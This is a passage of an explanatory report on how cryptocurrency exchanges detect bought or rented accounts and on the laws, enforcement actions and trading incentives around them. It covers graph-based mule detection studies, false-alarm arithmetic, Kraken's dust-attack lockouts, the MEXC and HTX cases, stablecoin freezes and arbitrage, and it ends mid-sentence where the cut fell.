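NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends sending a notice to an address the company has independently confirmed, so that mules who don't know about the account can object, though a willing seller would ignore it.

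### Finding the same person twice

An exchange can also compare each new face with those of its existing customers, in case the same person has signed up under another name. This can catch forgers who reuse a photo and people who take the face check for several accounts at the same exchange. It can't show that someone has done so at other exchanges unless the companies share their data.

When a search compares millions of faces, even a good one matches some people who only look alike. NIST allows a false match in no more than one search in 1,000. An exchange that ran this search for 10 million customers could have up to 10,000 false matches, some of them between twins. NIST forbids companies to reject an applicant because of a match until a human has reviewed it.

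The rest of the picture can be as revealing as the face. The North Korean hackers who put different faces on the same body in a white T-shirt could have passed a face search, but a search for similar images might have caught them. Repeated backgrounds also helped investigators connect the 144 OKX accounts.

### Devices and changes after a handover

An exchange can record the device and internet address used for each login. Device fingerprinting combines a device's hardware and software characteristics into an identifier, so the exchange can recognise a phone that logs in to a second account, even if the two accounts have different names and passwords.

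When a seller hands over an account, the login device often changes. The next login may come from another country, and an account that was idle for months may suddenly become busy. But honest customers also buy new phones, move abroad and resume trading after a long break. If a dealer has controlled an account from the beginning, there may be no change to detect.

FinCEN advises looking more closely at an account when its IP address doesn't fit the customer's profile, when the account is new and makes a rapid series of transactions, or when money leaves as soon as it arrives. It stresses that no single sign is conclusive. FinCEN also lists a high volume of payments to risky recipients such as cryptocurrency exchanges. That sign may help a bank, but it is little use to an exchange, because all of an exchange's customers deal in cryptocurrency.

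FATF's *Virtual Assets*, a list of warning signs for the industry, includes customers who seem unfamiliar with the technology and describes them as potential mules or scam victims. Mules and victims can behave similarly, since both may open an account on someone else's instructions and immediately send the money away. Wrongly accusing a victim would be particularly unfair, because the victim needs a warning instead.

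Most of these signs help detect accounts that pass money along. They are less useful against a barred trader who deposits savings, buys bitcoin and holds it, because an ordinary customer might do the same. The signs also help only if the exchange acts on them.

### Turning links into a graph

A small coincidence between two accounts means more when it recurs across a group. To find such groups, an exchange can represent its customers as a graph. Each account is a point, called a node, and a line, called an edge, connects two accounts that share something, such as a device, a phone number or an outside address they both send money to.

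In a graph that links accounts sharing a device or a payment address, five accounts can have at most ten links between them. Five customers picked at random would probably have none, so an investigator has good reason to start with a group that has nine of the ten possible links. The OKX network would have stood out because most of its accounts shared internet addresses with others in the group.

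Some links between accounts are stronger evidence than others. Thousands of strangers may use the same university network, but few people share a phone with a stranger. Families and small offices form dense clusters too, so the exchange also has to consider what the accounts do.

A graph can become unmanageably large if it connects every pair of accounts that share a detail. When 100 customers have the same address, connecting every pair takes 4,950 edges. If the address is its own node, the graph needs only 100 edges, one from each customer to the address.

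This method can catch both forged and borrowed identities, because the evidence comes from how the controller runs the accounts. It works best against someone who runs many accounts. A trader who borrows one account from a cousin creates no cluster, and any link between the two looks like an ordinary family connection.

### Two studies of bank accounts

Two studies from 2026 measured how well software can find mule accounts at banks. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used five years of Indian data released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. Investigators had confirmed 2,488 of the 94,063 usable accounts (2.6%) as mules.

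Ahmad and Deodhar's graph had nodes for accounts, customers, transactions, addresses, postcodes, bank branches and the other parties to each payment. The model gives every node a numerical description, then updates it three times using the descriptions of neighbouring nodes. An account's final score therefore reflects the nodes around it as well as its own history. To keep the test realistic, they removed any evidence from the day a mule was flagged onwards, because traces of the investigation would have revealed which accounts were mules.

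They then tested the model on 14,110 accounts it had not been trained on. It caught 337 of the 373 mules and wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, or 0.5%. They also tested three conventional models, which used summaries of each account's own history but no information about its neighbours. The best overall caught 222 mules with 58 false alarms, while another caught 236 with 88.

Among the 100 accounts that each model ranked as most suspicious, one conventional model correctly identified 99 mules and the graph model 92. Among the top 500, the graph model was right 68% of the time and the conventional models about 56%. A team that can investigate only 100 accounts might therefore do better with a conventional model, but it would find only about a quarter of the mules.

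It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graph method. Letting the model sample more of each account's surroundings helped about as much as switching from a conventional model to a graph model. Ahmad and Deodhar also cite earlier research in which conventional models matched graph models once they were given simple summaries of each account's neighbours. Information about the neighbours may therefore matter more than the type of model.

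The second study comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore that already uses its system on real customers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional model that uses 280 measures of a customer's payments, accounts and connections, including links to people the bank has already reported as suspicious. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them.

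In a month of live use, analysts found that 89% of the alerts they reviewed were for mules, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier fixed rules. Alerts also rose from 211 a month to 302. If those rates held for all alerts, the bank went from finding about 130 mules a month to about 270.

Some alerts were for accounts that had moved little money and had no clearly suspicious transactions yet. Analysts said they could watch these accounts for a few weeks and that suspicious activity often followed. This is encouraging, because closing an account after the money has gone does little for the victims.

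In a separate test on cases from December 2025, the OCBC model caught about 82% of the mules, and about 91% of the accounts it flagged were mules. But the test included only cases that analysts had reviewed, so the 82% doesn't measure how many of all the bank's mules the model would catch.

It is unclear how well either result would carry over to exchanges. Exchanges can trace deposits on public blockchains, for example, but they may know less than a bank does about a customer's salary and everyday spending. The Indian study also left out internet addresses because those fields were mostly blank, so it didn't test the kind of link that helped expose the OKX network.

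Both studies also looked for accounts that moved criminal money, regardless of who logged in. Many bank mules operate their own accounts on someone else's instructions. A bought account used to invest a legitimate salary wouldn't count as a mule in either study, so the results don't show whether the models would find it.

### Tracing deposits and asking for the face again

An exchange can trace each deposit back along the blockchain and check whether it came from a wallet with known links to crime or sanctions. This check doesn't depend on whose name is on the account, so it can expose a rented account even if its documents are perfect.

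However, tracing shows where the money came from, not who is logged in. It triggers no alert when the money is legitimate or no one has flagged the wallet yet, as with the Iranian transfers at Binance.

An exchange can detect a handover more directly by asking the named owner to appear again, for example before a large withdrawal. The buyer of an account will usually fail this check, but a cooperative owner can pass it for whoever runs the account, and so can a captive in a scam compound. NIST recommends training staff to notice signs of coercion, but they can only do so if a staff member takes part in the check.

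Frequent rechecks would also inconvenience many honest customers. NIST allows software to reject the right person once in 100 attempts. At that rate, an exchange that rechecked a million honest customers could expect 10,000 to fail on the first try. NIST also allows performance to be up to 25% worse for a particular sex, age group or skin tone than for customers overall. It therefore makes sense to save the check for important transactions or accounts that already look suspicious.

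| Layer | Fabricated identity | Bought account, real seller | Rented account, real owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Can catch it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Liveness and synthetic-video checks | Can catch a fake face | Miss it | Miss it |
| Search for repeated faces and documents | Can catch reused material | Can catch a seller with several accounts | Can catch an owner with several accounts |
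| Device and behaviour signals | Can reveal odd use | Can reveal the handover | Can reveal the handover |
| Links between accounts | Can reveal a group | Can reveal a group | Can reveal a group |
| Deposit tracing | Can reveal known dirty money | Can reveal known dirty money | Can reveal known dirty money |
| Renewed face check | Can catch a fake that the controller can't repeat | Catches it unless the seller returns or the buyer fakes the face | Misses it while the owner cooperates |

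### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose an exchange has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are mules, and its test catches 90% of the mules but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test flags 9,000 mules and 99,900 honest customers, so only about 8% of the 108,900 flagged accounts are mules.

The exchange could then run a second, equally accurate test on the flagged accounts. If the two tests are independent, the second flags 90% of the 9,000 mules and only 1% of the 99,900 honest customers. That leaves 9,099 accounts, of which 89% are mules. False alarms fall from 99,900 to 999, but the exchange now misses 1,900 mules instead of 1,000.

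Two tests are independent if an honest customer wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than other honest customers to fail the second. Real signals are seldom independent, because one innocent event can trigger several of them. For example, a student who moves abroad may log in from a new country, on a new phone, through a shared university network, and start receiving money from relatives.

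If the second test instead wrongly flags 10% of the honest customers who failed the first, most of the flagged accounts belong to honest people, even if the test catches just as many mules.

| Test applied | Mules flagged | Honest customers flagged | Mules as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |
| Both tests, with related mistakes | 8,100 | 9,990 | 45% |

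Different tests can also miss the same mules. An owner who cooperates with the controller can pass the document check, the liveness check and every later face check, so more checks of this kind give the exchange little new information.

The same arithmetic applies to the Indian study, where 83% of the flagged accounts were mules. Mules made up 2.6% of that sample, but they are only 0.1% of accounts at the imaginary exchange. With the same error rates, the model would flag about 9,000 mules and 49,500 honest customers there, so only 15% of its alerts would be right.

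At the OCBC team's pace of 100 cases a week, investigating the 108,900 accounts that the first test flagged would take about 21 years, and investigating the 9,099 left after two independent tests would take about 21 months. An exchange can hire more analysts, investigate only the most suspicious accounts, or let software restrict customers before anyone reviews the case.

### Kraken's locked customers

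Kraken took the last of these options in August 2026. Between 17 and 24 August, nearly 12,000 deposits, typically worth between a few cents and a couple of dollars, reached addresses associated with Kraken, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Kraken Temporarily Locks User Accounts After Dust Attack from Sanctioned HTX-Linked Wallet* (2026). They came from a wallet associated with HTX, an exchange under British and EU sanctions, so Kraken's screening software flagged them and locked the customers' accounts.

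The customers had done nothing to cause this. *12,000 Tiny Transfers Put Kraken's Compliance Controls to the Test* (Chepkova, 2026) explains that sanctions screening normally assumes a payment is related to the recipient's own behaviour. But anyone can send coins to a public blockchain address, and the recipient can't refuse them.

Kraken's staff reviewed the accounts and restored access, but the exchange kept the sanctioned money on hold. Kraken doesn't know who sent the deposits, but a spokesperson quoted in Di Salvo's *Kraken Says 'Dust Attack' From Sanctioned HTX Wallet Locked Out Customers* said the senders probably expected them to trigger locks and disrupt many users.

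HTX denied responsibility and said it was investigating whether a third party had sent the money or someone had misidentified the wallet. The analytics firm Arkham had linked the wallet to HTX using addresses the exchange had published to prove its reserves. That is good evidence about who owned the wallet, but not about who ordered the transfers or why.

Kraken hasn't disclosed how many customers it locked out. The number could be well below 12,000, since one customer may have received several deposits. Something similar happened in 2022, when someone sent ether from the sanctioned mixer Tornado Cash to celebrities including the comedian Jimmy Fallon. Di Salvo notes that US authorities said they would not prosecute the recipients.

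Kraken was enforcing sanctions, but exchanges use the same kind of tracing to find bought accounts. An outsider can create a link to a sanctioned wallet for a few cents, so an unexpected deposit is poor evidence against the person who receives it. A customer who repeatedly accepts such deposits and sends the money on is much more suspicious.

Other false alarms affect some customers more than others. Age influenced the OCBC model's risk scores more than any other measure, and older people generally scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. Even if that is true, an honest pensioner is more likely to be investigated than an honest younger customer. The bank excludes gender and ethnicity from the model, but acknowledges that age and geography can also lead to discrimination.

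The analysts who make the final decision can be misled too. OCBC uses a language model to explain in plain English why an account looks suspicious. Analysts found these explanations easier to use than charts, but in tests the candidate models sometimes overstated a warning sign's importance tenfold. The bank tightened the model's instructions, and staff periodically review its explanations. NIST requires identity-checking services to give people a way to resolve problems with fraud checks, which matters most to customers the software has wrongly flagged.

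### How many accounts do exchanges miss?

Exchanges disclose much more about their procedures than about how many bought or rented accounts they catch. Kraken's statement on stolen and mule accounts describes what it does with them but doesn't give the number it finds. Binance reports a fall in its exposure to illicit wallets, but that figure measures money rather than accounts run by someone other than their owners.

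A count of closed accounts would still be hard to interpret, because it could rise if detection improved, if there were more mules, or if the exchange mistakenly closed more honest customers' accounts. To tell these causes apart, the exchange would need to know how many mules it had missed.

Detection software can't supply that number by itself, because it learns from past investigations. Ahmad and Deodhar had to treat every account that investigators hadn't confirmed as a mule as a normal one. If investigators had missed a group of mules, the model would have learned to classify their behaviour as normal. Testing wouldn't have revealed the error, because it used the same labels.

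An exchange could estimate its total number of mules by comparing the results of two detection methods. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. In the earlier example, suppose the exchange runs both tests on all 10 million accounts and investigates every alert. Each test catches 9,000 mules, including 8,100 that both tests catch. Multiplying 9,000 by 9,000 and dividing by 8,100 gives 10,000, which is the correct total.

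The calculation works only if the tests are independent. The more they tend to miss the same mules, the further the estimate falls below the true number. If both tend to catch the same careless mules, for example, they might have 8,900 in common. The estimate would then be about 9,100, and the exchange would not know that about 900 more mules existed.

An exchange could instead investigate accounts at random. If 0.1% of all accounts were mules, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. Investigators might not recognise them, however, because the owner of a rented account can still show a genuine passport and a matching face, and can claim to have made every trade.

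## What do the law and the exchanges' own incentives do about it?

When police investigate a bought or rented account, they first find the owner named in the exchange's files, who is usually the easiest person to find and often earned the least. Several Asian countries have made it easier to prosecute people who hand over accounts. In the United States, prosecutors have to charge the sale under older laws on fraud, identity theft and money laundering.

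### The person who sells or lends

Japan's Act on Prevention of Transfer of Criminal Proceeds has covered logins for cryptocurrency exchanges since 2017. Selling a login without a legitimate reason is an offence, even if the seller knows nothing about the buyer's plans, and so is buying one to pose as its owner. Japanese police record thousands of violations of the Act each year, but most involve bank accounts.

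Singapore changed its law because prosecutors were struggling to prove what mules knew. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said in 2023 that police had investigated more than 19,000 suspected money mules in three years, but prosecutors had charged fewer than 250 of them, or about 1.3%. Parliament then made it a crime to launder money rashly or negligently. In 2025 it allowed courts to sentence mules to caning.

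The laws differ most in what a prosecutor has to prove about the seller's state of mind:

| Country and law | What the seller must have known | Longest prison term when enacted | Does it cover exchange accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2017 extension of the Act | Nothing about the buyer's plans, if the seller was paid and had no legitimate reason | 1 year, or 3 for people who sell as a business | Yes, explicitly |
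| Thailand, 2023 decree on technology crime | Knew or should have known that someone would use the account for a crime | 3 years, or 5 for brokers | Names bank and e-money accounts; a 2025 amendment gave digital-asset firms duties under the decree |
| Philippines, Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 | That the account was for the proceeds of crime | 8 years | Names e-wallets, and probably reaches exchanges that the central bank supervises |
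| Singapore, 2023 amendments | Rashness or negligence is enough | 5 years for rashness, 3 for negligence | Covers criminal proceeds of any kind |

Only the Japanese offence clearly covers selling an account to someone who wants to invest legally earned savings. The other three require a link to crime, as does Brazil's new offence.

The United States has no general federal offence of selling an exchange account. Wire fraud and money laundering both carry up to 20 years in prison, far more than any of the Asian offences, but they are harder to prove against a seller. For laundering, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the money came from a crime or deliberately avoided finding out. This requirement protects people like the unwitting recruits in Oleg Korniev's network.

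Aggravated identity theft adds two years to a sentence for certain other crimes. The charge fits a dealer who opens accounts with stolen passports better than a person who sells an account in their own name. It doesn't fit the use of a wholly invented identity, because the Supreme Court decided in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that defendants must have known the identity belonged to a real person.

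Even a strict criminal law may do little to deter people who are paid $20 or $30 to pass an exchange's face check for someone else. Many live in a different country from both the exchange and its regulator, and their local police may never hear about the account. Some are captives in scam compounds, and punishing them would be unjust and ineffective. The laws are more likely to deter a student or migrant who lives in the country where police are investigating and has heard that lending an account is a crime.

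### The buyer

A buyer who launders money through the account commits the same crimes as any other launderer. A barred trader who uses legitimate savings is harder to prosecute. The trader has lied to the exchange, but American wire fraud also requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a lie used to obtain money or property can be fraud even if the victim suffers no overall loss. That helps prosecutors, but it is debatable whether an exchange gives up any property by opening an account.

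Sanctions law is stricter. American authorities can impose civil penalties without proving that the offender knew about the violation. An American who lends an account to a cousin in Iran could therefore owe a penalty even if the cousin only bought bitcoin. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The law also covers people abroad who cause an American company to break sanctions, such as a sanctioned buyer who deceives an American exchange.

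Many buyers are more likely to lose the account's balance than to go to prison. Police have to identify a buyer before they can prosecute, but an exchange can freeze the account without knowing who controls it.

### Three guilty pleas

Binance, KuCoin and OKX have all pleaded guilty in the United States. The cases were mainly about identity checks the exchanges hadn't carried out, rather than accounts whose owners had passed a check so that someone else could use them.

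| Exchange | Guilty plea | Failure in its identity checks | Fines and forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | November 2023 | For years, let customers open accounts with little more than an email address | About $4.3 billion |
| KuCoin | January 2025 | Required no identification until mid-2023 | Nearly $300 million |
| OKX | February 2025 | For years, let customers trade without identity checks | More than $500 million |

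OKX officially banned Americans but served them anyway. Anyone who could sign up with false details had no need to buy an account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an OKX employee advised a prospective American customer to enter a different country and a made-up identity number.

Binance pleaded guilty to charges involving its anti-money-laundering controls, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions violations. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, paid a $50 million fine and received a four-month prison sentence. ICIJ notes that Binance had to accept two outside monitors and OKX had to accept a compliance consultant.

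By pushing exchanges to check identities, these cases probably also increased demand for verified accounts, as Binance's ID requirement may have done in Iran.

US policy toward exchanges has also changed since Binance's plea. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, and regulators dropped civil cases against Binance, Coinbase and Kraken. The Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency unit and said it would pursue criminals who use exchanges but not the exchanges. But it continued the criminal case against OKX, and in 2026 the Treasury took action against another large exchange.

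### Cutting off MEXC

On 6 November 2026, FinCEN declared MEXC, an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles, a "primary money laundering concern" linked to Russian illicit finance. The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global’s Access to the U.S. Financial System* reports that at least $16 billion in illicit finance passed through MEXC. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the $16.7 Billion Crypto Pipeline Treasury Says Helped Russia Evade Sanctions* (2026) gives a figure of $16.7 billion for the five years to May 2026.

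About $1.5 billion of this involved the evasion of sanctions on Russia, $1.87 billion had some exposure to Iran, and $1.99 billion had links to cybercrime. Even if none of these overlap, they add up to only $5.4 billion, so most of the estimate must come from other activity. All these numbers are the Treasury's assessments, which are based partly on unpublished information and haven't been tested in court.

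FinCEN alleges that MEXC facilitated about $350,000 in payments to Sim Hyon Sop between June and September 2025, even though the United States had sanctioned him in 2023. Sim is the North Korean bank representative whose wallet had earlier received the IT workers' wages.

FinCEN concluded that MEXC's controls were inadequate, but according to Bureaucracy Times, the order doesn't give enough evidence to show why they failed in each case. Customers could have hidden behind intermediaries, the exchange could have screened them badly, or it could have knowingly accepted the risk. We therefore can't use the $16.7 billion to estimate how much money passed through bought or rented accounts.

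The order bans American banks, brokers and money-transfer firms from sending funds to MEXC or receiving funds from it, but it doesn't freeze customers' balances. *MEXC Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026) quotes MEXC's chief executive, Vugar Usi, making the same point and saying that trading and withdrawals were continuing. Usi also said the exchange had begun an outside review of its controls.

The ban was due to start on 10 December. On 4 December, FinCEN postponed it to 9 January 2027 and left the rest of the order unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026).

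### HTX leaves Britain

HTX is under British and EU sanctions, and Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, took it to court for promoting its services illegally. In October 2026, the FCA (2026) announced that HTX had promised the High Court not to knowingly promote its services unlawfully to British consumers.

HTX admitted no wrongdoing, and its promises last until October 2031. New British users can't sign up, and existing ones can no longer make deposits. *HTX Exited the U.K. After Settling the FCA's Case* (2026) says HTX kept advertising in Britain after the regulator warned it in October 2023. The case was about advertising, not identity checks, but it reduces the number of people in Britain HTX can recruit as customers.

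### Do exchanges profit from accounts they should close?

John Griffin, a blockchain data expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told ICIJ that exchanges have an incentive to let criminals stay because they would lose "a big revenue source" by removing them. Exchanges earn most of their revenue from transaction fees, so in principle a launderer is as profitable as an honest customer who makes the same trades.

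The argument is weaker for accounts that criminals only use to pass money through. The OKX scam network paid at most an estimated $125,000 in fees on its transfers to the seized addresses. Even if OKX had kept all of it, that would be tiny compared with its penalty of more than $500 million.

The known flows are also small compared with the exchanges' total business. If every dollar of the $408 million that Huione transferred to Binance accounts had been traded once at a 0.1% fee, Binance would have earned about $408,000. ICIJ cites an estimate that Binance handled $18.4 trillion in trades in 2023, about 45,000 times the amount Huione transferred.

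The share may have been larger at MEXC. The illicit $16.7 billion averages about $9 million a day over five years. According to *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026), the Treasury says MEXC was processing more than $1 billion a day in September 2026. The illicit share would then be just under 1%, although the two figures cover different periods and may measure different things.

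These calculations include only money identified as illicit, so the true shares are higher. Launderers who swap coins several times also pay more in fees. But given these figures, Griffin's argument seems stronger if it includes the cost of looking for criminals. An exchange has to pay investigators, delay sign-ups and risk driving away honest customers, who probably bring in far more revenue than the criminals it would catch. In a related accusation, US authorities said Binance and Zhao had put growth and personal wealth ahead of obeying the law.

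Fines are meant to change this calculation, and $4.3 billion is enough to make poor checks expensive. But Binance received the Huione money after its guilty plea, while the two monitors were in place. OKX accounts received more than $161 million from Huione after the Treasury labelled the group a money-laundering concern in May 2025. Either the exchanges did too little, or the checks they had agreed to improve were too weak to stop the deposits.

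### What exchanges say in reply

Exchanges answer that they work closely with the police, and some cases support this claim. OKX was working with Tether when Tether reported the proceeds of the 144-account network to the US Secret Service. If OKX had cared only about fees, it would have had little reason to help. But the network had been active for about a year by then.

Coinbase accounts had sent more than $700,000 to a Binance address that the US Treasury attributes to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. Coinbase told ICIJ that it knew about the transfers and that its communications with the government led to sanctions on the address. OKX says the authorities privately thanked it for its help in a separate case about drug traffickers.

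In all of these cases, the exchange helped after money had moved, and the companies had reason to publicise what they did. But American law generally forbids a financial firm to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so exchanges may have reported other networks that outsiders will never hear about.

More than a dozen former compliance workers at large exchanges, including OKX and Binance, told ICIJ and the Toronto Star that they could hardly keep up with criminals. That would explain late reports even if the exchanges had no wish to protect their fees. But management decides how many investigators to hire, so the incentive Griffin describes can also cause a staff shortage.

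Binance also says that the technology doesn't let it block incoming deposits. This is true, as Kraken's locked-out customers discovered, but an exchange can stop the recipient from trading or withdrawing those coins. After the order against MEXC, Binance said it would hold deposits from that exchange for review and refuse to send money there, according to Stone. OKX's founder, Star Xu, warned customers that OKX might freeze funds they sent directly from MEXC.

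Both exchanges acted before the ban took effect, so they can respond quickly when the source is well known and the warning is public. OKX was slower to act on Huione. It says it was already monitoring one of the group's addresses more closely before the Treasury's warning in May 2025, but it paused all dealings with Huione only after the Treasury finalised its decision in October. By then, ICIJ had also sent it detailed questions. FinCEN's final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), bound American financial institutions from 17 November.

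Blocking a whole exchange also affects honest people. The receiving exchange can't tell from the blockchain whether a deposit from MEXC belongs to a sanctioned Russian firm or an ordinary customer. It has to ask its customer, and a named owner who is cooperating with the account's controller can give a false answer.

### How weak supervision moves the problem

An account at a strict exchange is less necessary when a large, weakly supervised exchange offers the same trades. MEXC handled about 9% of trading on centralised exchanges worldwide as of December 2025, according to *Treasury Says Crypto Exchange MEXC Moved at Least $16 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). It operated in more than 170 countries and had no licence in the Seychelles.

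The Seychelles regulator, FSA Seychelles, took a long time to establish which company ran the exchange. A company previously associated with the exchange had lost its registration in 2023. In May 2026, after receiving complaints, the regulator announced in *FSA Takes Enforcement Action Against MX Global Ltd* that it had "positively and conclusively" identified the operator as a different company, which had never held a licence. A regulator can't inspect an exchange's identity checks very well if it doesn't know which company is responsible for them.

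Closing one such exchange will push some of its customers to another. Ehsan expects traders who leave MEXC to move mainly to other offshore platforms, because MEXC's terms already barred Americans and there was no large group waiting to join an American exchange. This prediction fits what happened at ShapeShift, where activity from addresses linked to criminals stopped when the exchange introduced identity checks.

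A launderer who moves to a smaller exchange may find fewer people to trade with, and larger exchanges may hold deposits that come from it. Turning the coins into money in a bank account may eventually require a verified account at a stricter exchange anyway. Pressure on weak exchanges could therefore make bought accounts at stricter ones more valuable.

American supervision has gaps too. According to ICIJ, several agencies supervise banks' controls against money laundering, while only the tax authority's small-business division, which is short of staff, supervises exchanges. FinCEN has withdrawn a proposal to extend record-keeping for cryptocurrency transfers and lower the threshold for some of its requirements, according to its *News Room*.

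From July 2027, the European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will forbid exchanges to keep anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide their users. From 2028, a new EU authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial firms, which can include exchanges. Britain's full licensing regime for cryptocurrency firms begins in October 2027. The ban on anonymous accounts won't catch bought accounts by itself, because they are registered under a name. Closer supervision could do more if inspectors ask how an exchange checks whether someone else has taken over an account after sign-up.

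### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

The company that issues a stablecoin can freeze its coins when an exchange is slow to act or the money has already left. It controls the coin's software and can block an address, so the person with the key can't send the coins held there. The issuer can sometimes also destroy the blocked coins and create the same number for a court or a victim. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

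This kind of freeze doesn't require knowing who controls the address. The OKX network lost about $225 million this way, even though the government hadn't publicly named any perpetrators when it went to court.

A stablecoin issuer's freeze works less well while the money is inside an exchange. Once the exchange has moved a deposit into its shared wallet, the issuer can't block one customer's share without blocking everyone else's. Only the exchange can freeze that customer's balance. The two kinds of freeze therefore complement each other, but if the exchange warns the issuer too late, the controller has time to swap the stablecoins for something else.

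Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, but stolen coins may still end up back at an exchange that can identify its customers. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, then used the service THORChain to swap large amounts of ether for bitcoin. Someone had to buy that ether, and when ICIJ asked the tracing firm ChainArgos to examine five Binance deposit addresses that received most of their funds from THORChain, the firm found a dramatic spike in activity.

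Some stablecoin issuers may also be unwilling to help police. FinCEN linked nearly $200 million of MEXC's activity to A7A5, a rouble-backed stablecoin that Bureaucracy Times describes in its account of Russian sanctions evasion. American police can't expect the same cooperation from A7A5's issuer as from Tether.

A freeze can also harm an innocent holder, such as a trader who accepted stolen coins as payment. In the OKX case, about 18 months passed between Tether's freeze and a judge's approval of the seizure. The freeze stopped the scammers from moving the money, but anyone with an honest claim to it had to wait.

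## What trading needs a verified account?

Someone who already owns cryptocurrency can use a decentralised exchange to make many of the same trades as a centralised exchange's customer, without verifying their identity. Decentralised exchanges require only a cryptographic key, which a computer program can hold as easily as a person. Fewer trades therefore require a verified account than one might expect.

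### What a key is enough for

Many decentralised exchanges use liquidity pools, which are reserves of two or more coins supplied by other users. A trader puts one coin in and takes another out, at a price that depends on how much of each coin the pool holds. The software charges a fee for each trade.

A trader can also borrow with only a key. Lending software typically requires collateral worth more than the loan, because it has no other way to recover the money if the borrower disappears. If the collateral loses too much value, someone else can repay the loan and buy the collateral at a discount, as Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib explain in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024).

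Some kinds of arbitrage (buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it costs more) don't need an account either. If two pools on the same blockchain have different prices, a program can buy from one and sell to the other in a single transaction. If the second trade fails, the first is cancelled too. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites earlier research that put the proceeds of arbitrage between decentralised exchanges at $277 million over 32 months.

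Arbitrage between two blockchains is riskier than on one because the trades are separate. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (2025) found that the five largest addresses made more than half of these trades. About two thirds used coins the trader already held on both blockchains and settled in nine seconds, while trades that had to move coins between blockchains took 242 seconds. A newcomer without much capital is therefore at a disadvantage, even though nobody checks identities.

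| Activity | With only a key | What a verified account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping coins | Pools and on-chain order books | Centralised order books |
| Betting on prices with borrowed money | Decentralised derivatives exchanges | Centralised derivatives exchanges, some with lower collateral requirements |
| Borrowing | Loans against collateral | Credit that depends on who the borrower is |
| Arbitrage | Between pools or blockchains | Between a pool and a centralised exchange |
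| Fee discounts at centralised exchanges | None | Lower fees for customers who trade a lot |
| Moving money to a bank | Not directly | Conversion and withdrawal |

An order book is a list of customers' offers to buy and sell. Small traders have a good reason to want access to a centralised one, because blockchain network fees make decentralised exchanges more expensive for all but large trades, according to other research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*

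### Arbitrage with a centralised exchange

Prices tend to move first on centralised exchanges. *A Dynamic Equilibrium Model for Automated Market Makers* (2026) reports strong evidence that prices on these exchanges help predict later prices on the blockchain, but no significant evidence of the reverse. A pool's price changes only when someone trades with the pool, and Ethereum processes transactions in blocks 12 seconds apart. If ether rises on Binance between two blocks, the pool still offers it at the old price.

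Anyone can look up Binance's prices, but only a customer can sell there. For a customer, the arbitrage usually works like this:

1. The trader notices that ether is cheaper in a pool than on the centralised exchange.
2. The trader sends an order to buy from the pool to a block builder, a business that assembles Ethereum's blocks, and offers a payment to have it included ahead of rival orders.
3. If the builder includes the order, the trader receives the ether.
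4. The trader sells the same amount of ether on the centralised exchange, often within a second or two.

The coins bought from the pool would take too long to reach the exchange, so the trader sells ether already in the account. The trader therefore has to keep a large balance there, and if the account was bought, the person it is registered to may be able to take that balance.

The profit is:

Profit = price gap − fees on both exchanges − payment for inclusion − any loss from price movement before the second trade

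Suppose a retail customer and a large firm see the same 0.30% gap on a $200,000 trade. The pool charges both 0.05%, but the centralised exchange charges the retail customer 0.10% and the firm 0.02%.

| | Retail trader | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap | $600 | $600 |
| Pool's fee | −$100 | −$100 |
| Centralised exchange's fee | −$200 | −$40 |
| Left to bid for inclusion | $300 | $460 |

The retail trader can't bid more than $300 without losing money. The large firm can bid $301, win the trade and keep $159 if the price doesn't move before it sells. *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (He, Yang and Zhou, 2025) models this kind of contest between two arbitrageurs, where the fee each pays determines whose trade goes first.

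A retail trader needs a price gap of more than 0.15% between two exchanges to cover their fees, while a large firm needs only 0.07%. The firm can therefore close many gaps before they become wide enough for the retail trader to profit.

The example also understates the firm's advantage because it gives both traders the same trade size. In practice, each purchase pushes up the pool's price, so a trader keeps buying until the remaining price gap only just covers the fees. Lower fees increase both the profit on each coin and the number of coins worth buying. In the model of Heimbach and colleagues, profit therefore grows roughly with the square of the difference between the initial gap and the fees. If the 0.30% is the gap before anyone trades and both traders choose their most profitable trade size, the large firm has about 2.4 times as much to bid as the retail trader, instead of about 1.5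 times.

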